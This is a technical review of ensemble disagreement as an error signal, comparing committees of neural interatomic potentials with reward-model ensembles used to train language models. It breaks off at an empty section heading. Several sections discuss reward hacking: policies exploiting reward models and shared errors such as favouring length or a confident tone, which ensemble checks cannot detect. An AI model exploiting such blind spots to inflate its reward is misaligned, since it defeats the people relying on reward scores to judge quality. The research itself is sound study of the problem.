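# Committee disagreement as a sign of error in interatomic potentials and in reward-model ensembles

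## What disagreement is and how the two fields use it

A committee, or ensemble, is a group of models trained separately for the same task and run on the same input. Disagreement is the spread of their predictions for that input. When the predictions scatter, at least some of them must be wrong. Close agreement makes it more likely that they are right, but this inference is weaker because the members may all have learned the same mistake. Disagreement is useful because researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answer.

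Two largely unrelated fields use disagreement among models. In atomistic simulation, where a computer follows the motion of individual atoms, it helps researchers decide which arrangements of atoms need a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. In language-model training, it helps them hold down the scores of responses whose quality is in doubt. Simulation papers mostly call the group of models a committee and language-model papers mostly call it an ensemble, but the construction is the same.

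### Interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and returns the energy of that arrangement. The force on each atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position. A molecular dynamics program uses these forces to move every atom a tiny step, recomputes the forces, and repeats this for as long as the available computing time allows. The resulting trajectory might show a crystal melting or an ion moving through a battery material.

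The energies can in principle be calculated from the Schrödinger equation, but they usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method that gives the energy and forces for one fixed arrangement of atoms. DFT is fast for a quantum-mechanical method, but simulations that run it at every step are still limited to a few hundred atoms and tens to hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second), according to Tokita and Behler (2023) in *Tutorial*. To get past this limit, researchers compute DFT results for a set of arrangements and fit a machine-learned potential, a flexible function such as a neural network, to them. The simulation then uses this potential in place of DFT and needs only a small fraction of the computation.

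A potential can have a lot of training data with little variety in it. Many potentials compute the total energy as a sum of contributions from single atoms, each of which depends only on the neighbours within a cutoff radius, and they learn from forces as well as energies. Tokita and Behler estimate that 10,000 structures of about 100 atoms each contain about three million numbers to learn from, but they point out that this count ignores variety. If the structures resemble one another, the average error on held-out structures can be arbitrarily low while the potential is useless elsewhere.

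Simulations tend to move away from the training data. Older, hand-built force fields have functional forms based on physical reasoning, which keeps them roughly sensible there. A neural network is far less constrained and can take almost any shape beyond its training points. Each step of the simulation follows the potential's own forces, so a modest error can push the atoms towards an arrangement that a DFT simulation would never reach, where the potential has no data and its errors are larger. A higher temperature, a defect or a rare reaction can also take the atoms outside the training data. The program still prints energies to the same number of decimal places, with no sign that they are less reliable. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes such extrapolation as sometimes silent and catastrophic.

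For most systems, training data cannot cover every possible arrangement of atoms in advance. Chepkasov and colleagues cite one training protocol that used 1,400 reference points for the four low-energy shapes of glycine, a very small molecule, and 6,300 DFT calculations for eight crystal structures of aluminium.

### Reward models

A reward model scores text, or behaviour more generally, in place of a human judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained simulated robots from human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people are poor at giving consistent scores and better at comparing. Each training example is therefore a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a record of which response the annotator preferred. The model is typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns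 a single number, $r(x,y)$, for the response $y$.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to the annotators' choices:

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

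Developers then use the score to improve a policy, the language model that writes the responses. The simplest method is best-of-$n$ selection: draw $n$ responses from the policy, score them all, and return the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights alone, but it does change the distribution of the text that users see. The customary measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide and grows as they separate. For best-of-$n$ the usual formula is

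$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

so that even $n=12{,}500$ amounts to only about 8.4 units (nats, since the logarithm is natural).

The other main method is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Here developers usually subtract a KL penalty, to keep the policy near its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

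A large $\beta$ permits little change. A small one lets the policy travel far in search of reward.

Either method can go too far. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and past some point its score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judge and optimising against smaller models that had learned from its labels. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ selection followed

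$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ are fitted constants. The curve climbs, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$, and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Researchers are still working out the details. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes that performance grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data. On that account a larger budget soon becomes worthless without a great many more labels.

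Like an interatomic potential in a simulation, a reward model used to optimise a policy is applied to inputs unlike its training data, and it helps produce those inputs. But a simulation enters regions where the potential may err in any direction, while optimisation pulls the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too high.

### The spread and where it comes from

Suppose a committee has $k$ members, and member $i$ returns the prediction $f_i(x)$ for an input $x$. The committee's prediction is the mean, and its disagreement is most often the standard deviation:

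$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(x),\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}.$$

Some authors use the variance, $s^2$. For a potential, $f$ may be the total energy or a force on one atom. Schran, Brezina and Marsalek (2020), in *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning*, prefer forces when they choose new training data, because each force belongs to a particular atom, so disagreement over it shows which part of the structure is causing the problem. Errors in the contributions of different atoms may also cancel in the total energy, which can make it look more accurate than those contributions are.

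Identical training runs would produce identical members and a spread of zero, so the runs must differ in some way. The easiest way to vary them is to start each neural network from different random weights, which lead to different final functions. Another is to resample the data. Schran and colleagues leave out a small random part of the training set for each member, while Christiano and colleagues draw a fresh sample with replacement for each, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all.

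Dropout and snapshots can each produce a spread of predictions from a single training run. Dropout, first used to reduce overfitting, switches off random units of a network during training. If the user leaves it on at prediction time, repeated runs on the same input give different answers. Snapshots are copies of one network saved at different points in its training. Both methods save computation, but the resulting committee members share most of their training history.

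A common history is harder to avoid in reward models, because nearly all of them start from a pretrained network, called the backbone. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) gave five members the same backbone and preference data, and varied only the random initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. They decided against training each member on a smaller sample of the data because this made each member worse. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They call an ensemble built from these five networks a pretrain ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained network and differ only in the seed used for the later training on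 preferences.

Committees of potentials typically have three to eight members, according to Chepkasov and colleagues, and the compute needed for training grows in proportion. Running a committee can take much less compute than running the same number of separate potentials if the members share part of the calculation. Schran and colleagues compute the numerical description of each atom's surroundings, which takes most of the compute, once for all members and evaluate only the small networks separately.

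### The offset in each prompt

For reward models, the spread can be meaningless. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any quantity $C(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Preference data therefore determine the reward only up to an offset for each prompt, and two training runs may produce different offsets.

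If one reward model scores two responses to the same prompt 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0, both imply the same 73% preference for the first response, so they agree completely about how the responses compare. Yet the standard deviation of their scores is 2 for each response, and a rule that takes the lower score will always return the second model's. The mean is safer under best-of-$n$ selection, because the average offset is the same for all candidates and cannot change their order. Offsets can change the order when the minimum, the median or the variance is used.

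Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this during training by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which pushes the scores towards values centred on zero. In the example, both models would move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would disappear. Gao and colleagues recentre each reward model so that the initial policy's average reward is zero. This makes the models comparable overall but doesn't remove offsets that vary between prompts. Another option is to measure the spread of predicted preferences instead of scores, because the offset has already cancelled in each preference.

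Potentials have a milder version of the problem. Adding a constant to the whole energy surface changes no force, which is another reason for Schran and colleagues to compare forces. But DFT supplies an energy for every training structure, so the committee members can all learn the same zero. Preference labels don't supply a reward value, so reward models trained on them have no common zero to learn. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't have this problem.

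### Asking for a label or lowering the score

Disagreement was first used to decide which data to label. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a learner that has to discover a yes-or-no rule and may choose which examples a teacher labels. The method trains an even number of "students" on the labels so far, then looks for an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. Either answer from the teacher eliminates a large share of the rules that still fit the data. With a very large committee, it eliminates exactly half of them, which provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

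Their simplest case is the game of high–low, where the rule is a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. With random questions, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of questions, because the answers to most of them are already known. With the committee's questions, the error falls exponentially. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that a committee of two is enough for the exponential rate, provided the information gain per question stays above some positive minimum.

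In the 1992 analysis by Seung and colleagues, disagreement estimates how much the learner would learn from an answer, which is different from how large its current error is. The analysis also assumes that some setting of the learner's weights reproduces the true rule perfectly, which isn't guaranteed for an interatomic potential or a reward model.

In a 2012 study of copper surfaces, Artrith and Behler compared neural-network potentials and ran further reference calculations on the configurations where the networks differed. Chepkasov and colleagues credit them with an early application of committee disagreement to interatomic potentials. Most committees of potentials are still used this way. Researchers run density functional theory (DFT) calculations where the members disagree and add the results to the training set.

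Christiano and colleagues also used disagreement in learning rewards, training three reward predictors to help choose which pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games to show people. They collected ten times as many candidate pairs as they would show, had each predictor estimate which clip a person would prefer, and selected the pairs for which the three estimates had the highest variance. They describe the method as a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse in some tasks.

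In recent work on language models, the emphasis has shifted to using the ensemble to set each response's reward during training, because the policy produces far more responses than people could judge. The rules for combining the members' scores differ in how they treat disagreement. Besides the mean, Coste and colleagues tested the minimum, $\min_i r_i(x,y)$, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\bar r(x,y)-\lambda s^2(x,y)$. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

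In an invented example, five reward models give response A the scores 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.8, and response B the scores 1.3, 1.4, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.30 | A |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.30 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 1.20 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | 1.30 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.50 | 1.24 | B |

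Under the mean, one member's very high score is enough for A to be selected. The other rules prevent this, but they also reject the better response if that member was right. A suitable value for the multiple $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a value that works for one set of reward models may be far too strict for another.

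The difference between the fields is more a matter of habit than of principle. Schran and colleagues add an artificial energy to a simulation whenever the committee's energy disagreement $s_E$ exceeds a threshold $s_0$, which is very close to a reward penalty. This term, $\tfrac{1}{2}b\,(s_E-s_0)^2$ with an adjustable stiffness $b$, acts like a spring that pushes the atoms back towards arrangements similar to those in the training data.

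However, the two uses fail in different ways. A false alarm from a committee of potentials leads to one unnecessary DFT calculation, and the new label may still be useful. A false alarm from a reward ensemble lowers the reward for a good response, and nobody learns that the response was good. Missed errors are worse in both fields. If all members share an error, rather than each making its own, their disagreement stays small, so the potential receives no new label at that point and the policy receives full reward for a bad response.

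### Three senses of "informative"

Papers in both fields report that disagreement is informative about error, but not always in the same sense. A committee can do well in one sense and badly in another.

The most common claim is that inputs with a larger spread tend to have larger errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested this with an ensemble of five preference models and a synthetic judge that supplied the correct answers. The ensemble chose correctly 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the highest. The AUROC was 0.670, which means that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Variance therefore helps rank predictions by their risk of error, but only roughly. For potentials, Chepkasov and colleagues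 warn that several recent comparisons found only a weak and unreliable correlation between committee disagreement and true error.

Calibration is stricter than ranking because it requires the stated uncertainty to match the size of the observed errors. If a committee's spread implies 90% intervals, about 90% of the reference values should fall inside them. A spread that is always a tenth of the true error ranks every input correctly but understates each error by a factor of ten. That is good enough for picking the next hundred structures for DFT, which only requires the ranking. A reward penalty also depends on the size of the spread, because it subtracts the spread from a score, and a spread that is too small barely lowers an inflated score.

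In its most modest sense, disagreement is a warning of gross failure. Tokita and Behler give a rule of thumb for comparing the spread among the potentials with their typical error on known structures (the root-mean-square error). If the two are similar, they treat the prediction as reliable. If the spread is much larger, the structure lies far from the training data and needs a reference calculation. The test needs only two networks and can detect when a simulation has moved far from the training data, but it helps little in choosing between two structures that both pass.

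## What theory says disagreement can and cannot measure

An exact identity links a committee's disagreement to its error on any single input. Let $t$ be the correct answer, $f_i$ the prediction of member $i$, and $\bar f$ the mean of all $k$ predictions. Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the correct answer:

$$f_i-t=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-t).$$

Squaring this produces two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero over the members, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. What remains is

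$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-t)^2}_{\text{average squared error}}=\underbrace{(\bar f-t)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}}+\underbrace{s^2}_{\text{spread}},$$

where the spread is the variance of the predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, call the spread the ambiguity, and the identity has kept the name ambiguity decomposition. It assumes nothing about the members or their training.

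Two invented committees of three show how little the spread may reveal about the error of the mean.

| Errors of the members | Average squared error | Squared error of the mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 4.007 | 4.000 | 0.007 |
| −2.0, 0.1, 1.9 | 2.540 | 0 | 2.540 |

The committee whose members all have errors near 2 has a mean that is wrong by 2, while the scattered committee's mean is exactly right. Someone who saw only the predictions would still trust the first committee more, because its members agree almost perfectly.

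The squared error of the committee's mean equals the members' average squared error minus the spread. Since a square cannot be negative, the spread is never larger than the members' average squared error. A large spread therefore proves that the members are badly wrong on average, but a small spread can occur whether their errors are small or large. Simulations and policies normally use the committee's mean, and if two inputs have the same average member error, the mean is more accurate on the one where the members disagree more. People who build ensembles for accuracy therefore want disagreement, and *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that negative correlation learning, which trains members to differ from one another, uses this identity. Disagreement can warn of error in the mean only if the members' average squared error grows by more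 than the spread does from easy inputs to hard ones.

Disagreement within a committee can track its error. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 random points of a square wave and found that error and spread were strongly but not perfectly correlated along the curve. They also started committees from a single example and repeatedly added whichever of 800 random inputs had the largest spread. These committees ended with lower error than committees given random examples, and their results varied less between runs. This works partly because networks that all fit the same training point must agree near it, so a large spread suggests that the committee has little data there.

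The same paper describes the opposite case, a strongly biased ensemble. Its members implement nearly the same function, so they agree even far from the training data, and their mean is hardly better than a single member. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counts both bias and variance as parts of a model's uncertainty, and notes that ensemble methods mainly quantify the variance.

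Krogh and Vedelsby estimated the total error of the ensemble's mean prediction, and the estimate agreed well with the true value. They computed the spread of the members' predictions from unlabelled inputs, but they had to hold back labelled examples to measure the members' average error.

### How correlation changes the meaning of the spread

The identity doesn't determine how much of the members' error goes into the spread and how much stays in the mean. That depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Consider some class of inputs, such as the possible responses to one prompt or the configurations from one simulation. Suppose that over this class each member's error averages zero and has variance $v$, and that the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The squared sum of the errors contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, which gives

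$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-t)^2\big]=v\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\big]=v\,\frac{(k-1)(1-\rho)}{k}.$$

The two expressions add up to $v$, as the ambiguity decomposition requires. When $\rho$ is positive, it can be read as the fraction of the error variance that all members share, with the rest specific to each member.

The following values are arithmetic from these formulas for five members with $v=1$, and do not come from an experiment.

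| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected spread | Expected squared error of the mean | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 11.5 |

The individual members are equally inaccurate in every row. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the spread falls to a tenth of its original value, while the squared error of the mean more than quadruples. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of members would only lower the squared error from 0.92 to 0.90, because averaging cannot reduce the error that the members share.

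The last column matters for a common repair. Committees of potentials often understate their errors, and researchers then multiply the spread by a constant fitted on held-out reference calculations. The right constant for the variance is the ratio of squared error to spread:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{(k-1)(1-\rho)}.$$

The error variance $v$ cancels, so a fitted constant stays correct on harder inputs if shared and member-specific errors grow in the same proportion. It becomes wrong if the correlation $\rho$ changes. Fitting the constant where $\rho=0$ gives 0.25. Using that value where $\rho=0.9$ gives a predicted squared error of 0.02, but the true value is 0.92, which is 46 times as large. The typical error would be about 0.96, compared with a predicted 0.14.

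Fitting the constant on a mixture of both kinds of input would correct the average but leave each kind wrong. Using a different factor for each size of spread would still rank the two kinds in the wrong order if the correction assumed that error increases with spread, because here the inputs with the smaller spread have the larger error. Only new labels from the region where the committee is now being used can show that the relation between spread and error has changed.

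Committee members' errors might be more correlated away from the calibration data. If all the potentials ignore atoms beyond the same cutoff radius, they all miss long-range forces in structures where those forces matter. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned to favour a feature, such as length, that accompanied quality in the training data but no longer does in an optimised policy's responses. Using different random seeds doesn't remove either error.

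### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, develop this argument for reward models and for language models that act as judges. They write the score that member $i$ gives to response $y$ as

$$r_i(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_i(x)+e_i(x,y),$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_i$ an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and $e_i$ an error that depends on the response. They assume that developers have first put all the scores on a common scale, using calibration data kept apart from the data for training, search and evaluation. The errors average zero over the candidate responses to a prompt, since the offset absorbs any constant part. Otherwise their variances and correlations may take any values, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records.

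Geometrically, the $k$ scores of a response are one point in a space with $k$ dimensions. Along one line in this space, all the scores are equal. The ensemble mean depends only on the point's position along the line, and disagreement depends only on its distance from the line. These are perpendicular directions, so an error that moves all scores up together changes the mean and leaves the disagreement exactly as it was. With $\mathbf b$ for the list of offsets, and $P$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean from every entry of a list, the expected disagreement is

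$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\frac{1}{k}\lVert P\mathbf b\rVert^2+\frac{1}{k}\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma).$$

The term with $\mathbf b$ is the false disagreement caused by unequal offsets. The other term contains the response-dependent errors after removal of whatever the members have in common. If each error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent member-specific part $u_i$, the result is easier to read:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{k},\qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2]=\frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(u),$$

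with equal offsets for all members. The shared error $c$ appears in full in the error of the mean and is absent from the disagreement.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic of the scores can detect an error that all committee members share. Adding any function $h$ of the response that averages zero over the candidates to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. Suppose five reward models each give response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 1. A may really be better by two points, or the responses may be equally good and all five models may overrate A by two points because of its confident tone. The scores are identical in both cases, so anything computed from them is identical too. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs either further assumptions about the structure of the errors or an external measure of quality, which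 Afrin and Shihab call an anchor.

In atomistic simulation, a DFT calculation is an obvious anchor because it produces the quantity the potential is supposed to predict. For open-ended text, nobody can compute the true quality, so experimenters often use a stronger judge's estimate instead. Subtracting the same imperfect estimate from every member's score adds the same noise to every estimated error, which looks exactly like a shared error. If the anchor's noise is independent and has variance $\tau^2$, the apparent squared error of the mean rises by $\tau^2$, while disagreement doesn't change.

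Using two anchors can remove this contamination. The experimenter estimates the members' errors once with each anchor, then takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates. Independent anchor noise cancels in this covariance. In a simulation, the method recovered the true variance of 0.625 to within 0.002. It requires that the anchors' errors be unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's errors. That is more believable for an exact answer-checker paired with a learned judge than for two similar language models. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one of the judges was therefore a poor guide to quality.

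A panel of four real judges in the same paper reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. This corresponds to an average error correlation of roughly 0.56 in the equal-variance formula. That figure could be too high or too low because the paper measured errors against another learned judge. Independent noise in that judge would inflate the correlation, while mistakes it shared with the panel would cancel out when the errors were calculated and so lower it.

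### Guarantees for best-of-$n$ selection

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage that errors can do in best-of-$n$ selection, where the ensemble mean picks the winner from $n$ responses. The theorem needs an assumption about extreme errors: they must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with some known variance, a condition that mathematicians call sub-Gaussian. Let $v_{\text{mean}}$ be that variance for the error of the ensemble mean, with shared error included, and let $\bar b$ be the average offset. Then, with natural logarithms,

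$$\mathbb{E}[\text{winner's score}-\text{winner's quality}]\le \bar b+\sqrt{2\,v_{\text{mean}}\log n},$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best available quality}-\text{winner's quality}]\le 2\sqrt{2\,v_{\text{mean}}\log n}.$$

The second bound holds because the winner scored at least as high as the truly best response. If the winner's quality is lower, its error must exceed the best response's error by at least the difference in quality. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the $n$ candidates, and the offset cancels in that gap.

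With the normal errors and five members of the earlier example, the bound on the expected overstatement when choosing among 32 responses is 1.18 for $\rho=0$ and 2.53 for $\rho=0.9$, leaving out the offset. For 1,000 responses, the bounds are 1.66 and 3.57. The bound grows slowly with the number of responses and more with correlation, which also reduces the disagreement. For independent normal errors, the largest error among the candidates grows at the rate $\sqrt{\log n}$, but the paper does not show that the loss of quality grows as fast. In its simulations of 120 settings, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the bound.

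The guarantee extends to a search that learns from earlier scores if the assumption about extreme errors still holds for each new response, given everything that came before. This condition is hard to meet, because a search that has found a shared weakness will propose more responses that exploit it. Afrin and Shihab state that their result does not cover reinforcement learning in which the policy keeps changing and the condition can fail.

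One attempt to turn the theorem into a usable certificate replaced the assumed variance with a measured upper limit. On GSM8K, with 80 prompts for certification, the allowance for estimation error was about 0.61, far above the median estimated variance of 0.017. The certificate was valid but added no information beyond the known range of the scores. A useful one would take an estimated 100,000 or so pairs of responses.

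On the same problems, averaging the scores of five judges raised the rate of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over single judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and reduced the inflation of the winning scores. Taking the minimum score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement did not select correct answers detectably more often than the plain mean. The comparison used 120 test prompts and a small language model that solved only 3% of the problems, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

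### When disagreement equals the error rate

A result for classifiers is much more favourable. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and measured how often the two gave different labels to an unlabelled test image. Two networks that are each wrong on 30% of images could disagree on between 0% of images, if they make identical mistakes, and 60%, if they never fail on the same image. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. The values below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 training examples.

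| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. For a classifier with two classes, calibration means, for example, that among the inputs to which 80% of the runs assign class 0, 80% belong to class 0. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. A random run is wrong with the same probability, $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8$, where the first term is the chance that the answer is class 0 and the run predicts class 1, and the second is the chance of the reverse. The same argument works for any other percentage,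 so the two rates are equal over the whole dataset.

This doesn't contradict the results on shared error, because calibration rules out, by assumption, the case where all the runs agree on a wrong answer. Under calibration, the correct answer behaves like the prediction of one more run. In the correlation formulas, this corresponds to $\rho=0.5$, where the expected squared difference between two members equals the expected squared error of one.

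Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the theorem nearly empty. They show that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble predicts for itself, and that it matches the true error if the ensemble's probabilities are right. The same holds for a single network that outputs probabilities. In their example, class A is correct 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 20%. Two labels drawn from the model's probabilities differ 32% of the time, but a label drawn this way is wrong 62% of the time.

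Kirsch and Gal's more practical objection is that the method is circular. Checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and with those labels one could measure the error directly. One also cannot assume that calibration carries over from old data, because they found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on data like the training set. Jiang and colleagues accept that checking calibration requires labels, but argue that calibration seems safe to assume for data from the training distribution.

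Their own experiments on other data support a cautious reading. They trained networks on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Without labels, a user would not have known which cases were the exceptions.

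Even where the equality holds, it holds only on average over a dataset. Jiang and colleagues report earlier evidence that many inputs have more disagreement than error, many others have less, and the differences happen to cancel. Such an average could help estimate how often a classifier fails, but it is much less useful for deciding which structure needs a DFT calculation or which response deserves a lower reward.

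### Noisy labels and unavoidable error

The equality can also fail for predictors that perform well. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) constructed a yes-or-no task with partly random labels, so even the best possible classifier is wrong 15% of the time. Only the error above this floor, the excess error, is due to the learner. He trained several standard methods on 4,096 examples and compared copies trained on fresh samples with copies trained on the same sample under different random seeds.

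| Method | Test error | Excess error | Disagreement, new samples | Disagreement, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.154 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.213 | 0.063 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.273 | 0.124 | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.280 | 0.130 | 0.306 | 0.103 |

The random forest averages over many decision trees, which reduces the effect of individual wrong labels. Its copies nearly all give the best available answer, so they disagree on 1.4% of inputs but are wrong on 15.4%. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts the label of the closest training example, so its predictions are as random as the labels, and disagreement is close to test error. Nikolaou proves that when the most common prediction at each input is the best one, disagreement between copies trained on independent samples tracks excess error, though not necessarily total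 error.

Preference data are noisy in this way. If people prefer one response to another 70% of the time, perfect reward models would all predict 70%, with no disagreement, but the next annotator would still choose the lower-scored response 30% of the time. DFT labels for a fixed structure and fixed settings are nearly repeatable, so this kind of error should be much smaller for potentials.

Nikolaou's condition about the most common prediction also rules out shared error. It fails when labels are wrong more often in one direction than in the other, because all the learners then shift the class boundary in the same direction and agree where they are wrong.

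A committee whose members differ only in their seeds misses any uncertainty that comes from which training set was drawn. In the column for new seeds, copies of a nearest-neighbour rule agree completely, although they are wrong on 27% of inputs, because the rule involves no random choices and the copies have the same data. The other methods also disagree less across seeds than across samples, but for the deep networks of Jiang and colleagues the difference was small (0.307 across seeds against 0.348 across samples). How much such a committee misses therefore can't be stated in general.

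### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Developers often choose ensembles because they expect members to agree near the training data and to diverge away from it. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this idea with image classifiers. They measured the uncertainty of a set of predicted probabilities $p_c$ by $U=1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which is zero for complete confidence in one class and largest when all classes are equally likely. For an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities, this uncertainty is the sum of two terms:

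$$U(\text{ensemble})=\text{variance between members}+\text{average }U\text{ of the members}.$$

Suppose one network gives the label "cat" a probability of 90%, another gives it 10%, and the only alternative is "dog". Each network has fairly low uncertainty, $U=0.18$, but their average prediction of 50% has $U=0.5$. The difference of 0.32 comes from disagreement. If both networks had given "cat" 50%, the ensemble's uncertainty would still be 0.5, but none of it would come from disagreement.

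Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with five networks in each ensemble. They tested them on familiar images and on several shifted sets, including newly collected photographs, images from another source and artificially corrupted ones. Variance between members was higher on the shifted images. But among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the networks disagreed about as much on familiar images as on shifted ones. Any remaining gap was a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both.

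Disagreement rose out of distribution because the shifted sets contained more images about which each network was already unsure. It provided little evidence of unfamiliarity beyond the members' average confidence. The ensembles also improved on a single network for much the same images as a larger network did. On CIFAR-10, the two sets of image-by-image changes in a standard error score had a correlation of 0.81.

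This finding applies more readily to reward models than to potentials. A reward model gives a probability for each preference through the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can check whether the ensemble's disagreement adds anything to the uncertainty already in its members' probabilities. An ordinary potential gives no such confidence value, so the committee's spread may be useful simply because nothing else is available. The shifts that Abe and colleagues studied were also fairly mild, since the new images mostly showed the same classes of object. A simulation can push atoms into arrangements far less like the training data, and how committees behave there has to be checked directly against DFT.

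## Tests of potential committees against quantum-mechanical calculations

Researchers test a committee of potentials directly by computing DFT energies and forces for structures outside its training set, then comparing the error of the committee's mean prediction with the spread of its members' predictions. Error is measured relative to DFT, so a prediction that reproduces a DFT mistake counts as correct. The results depend heavily on how far the test structures lie from the training data. They also depend on whether researchers check that the spread ranks structures by error, that it matches the size of the error, or only that it flags gross failures.

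### The size of the error relative to the spread

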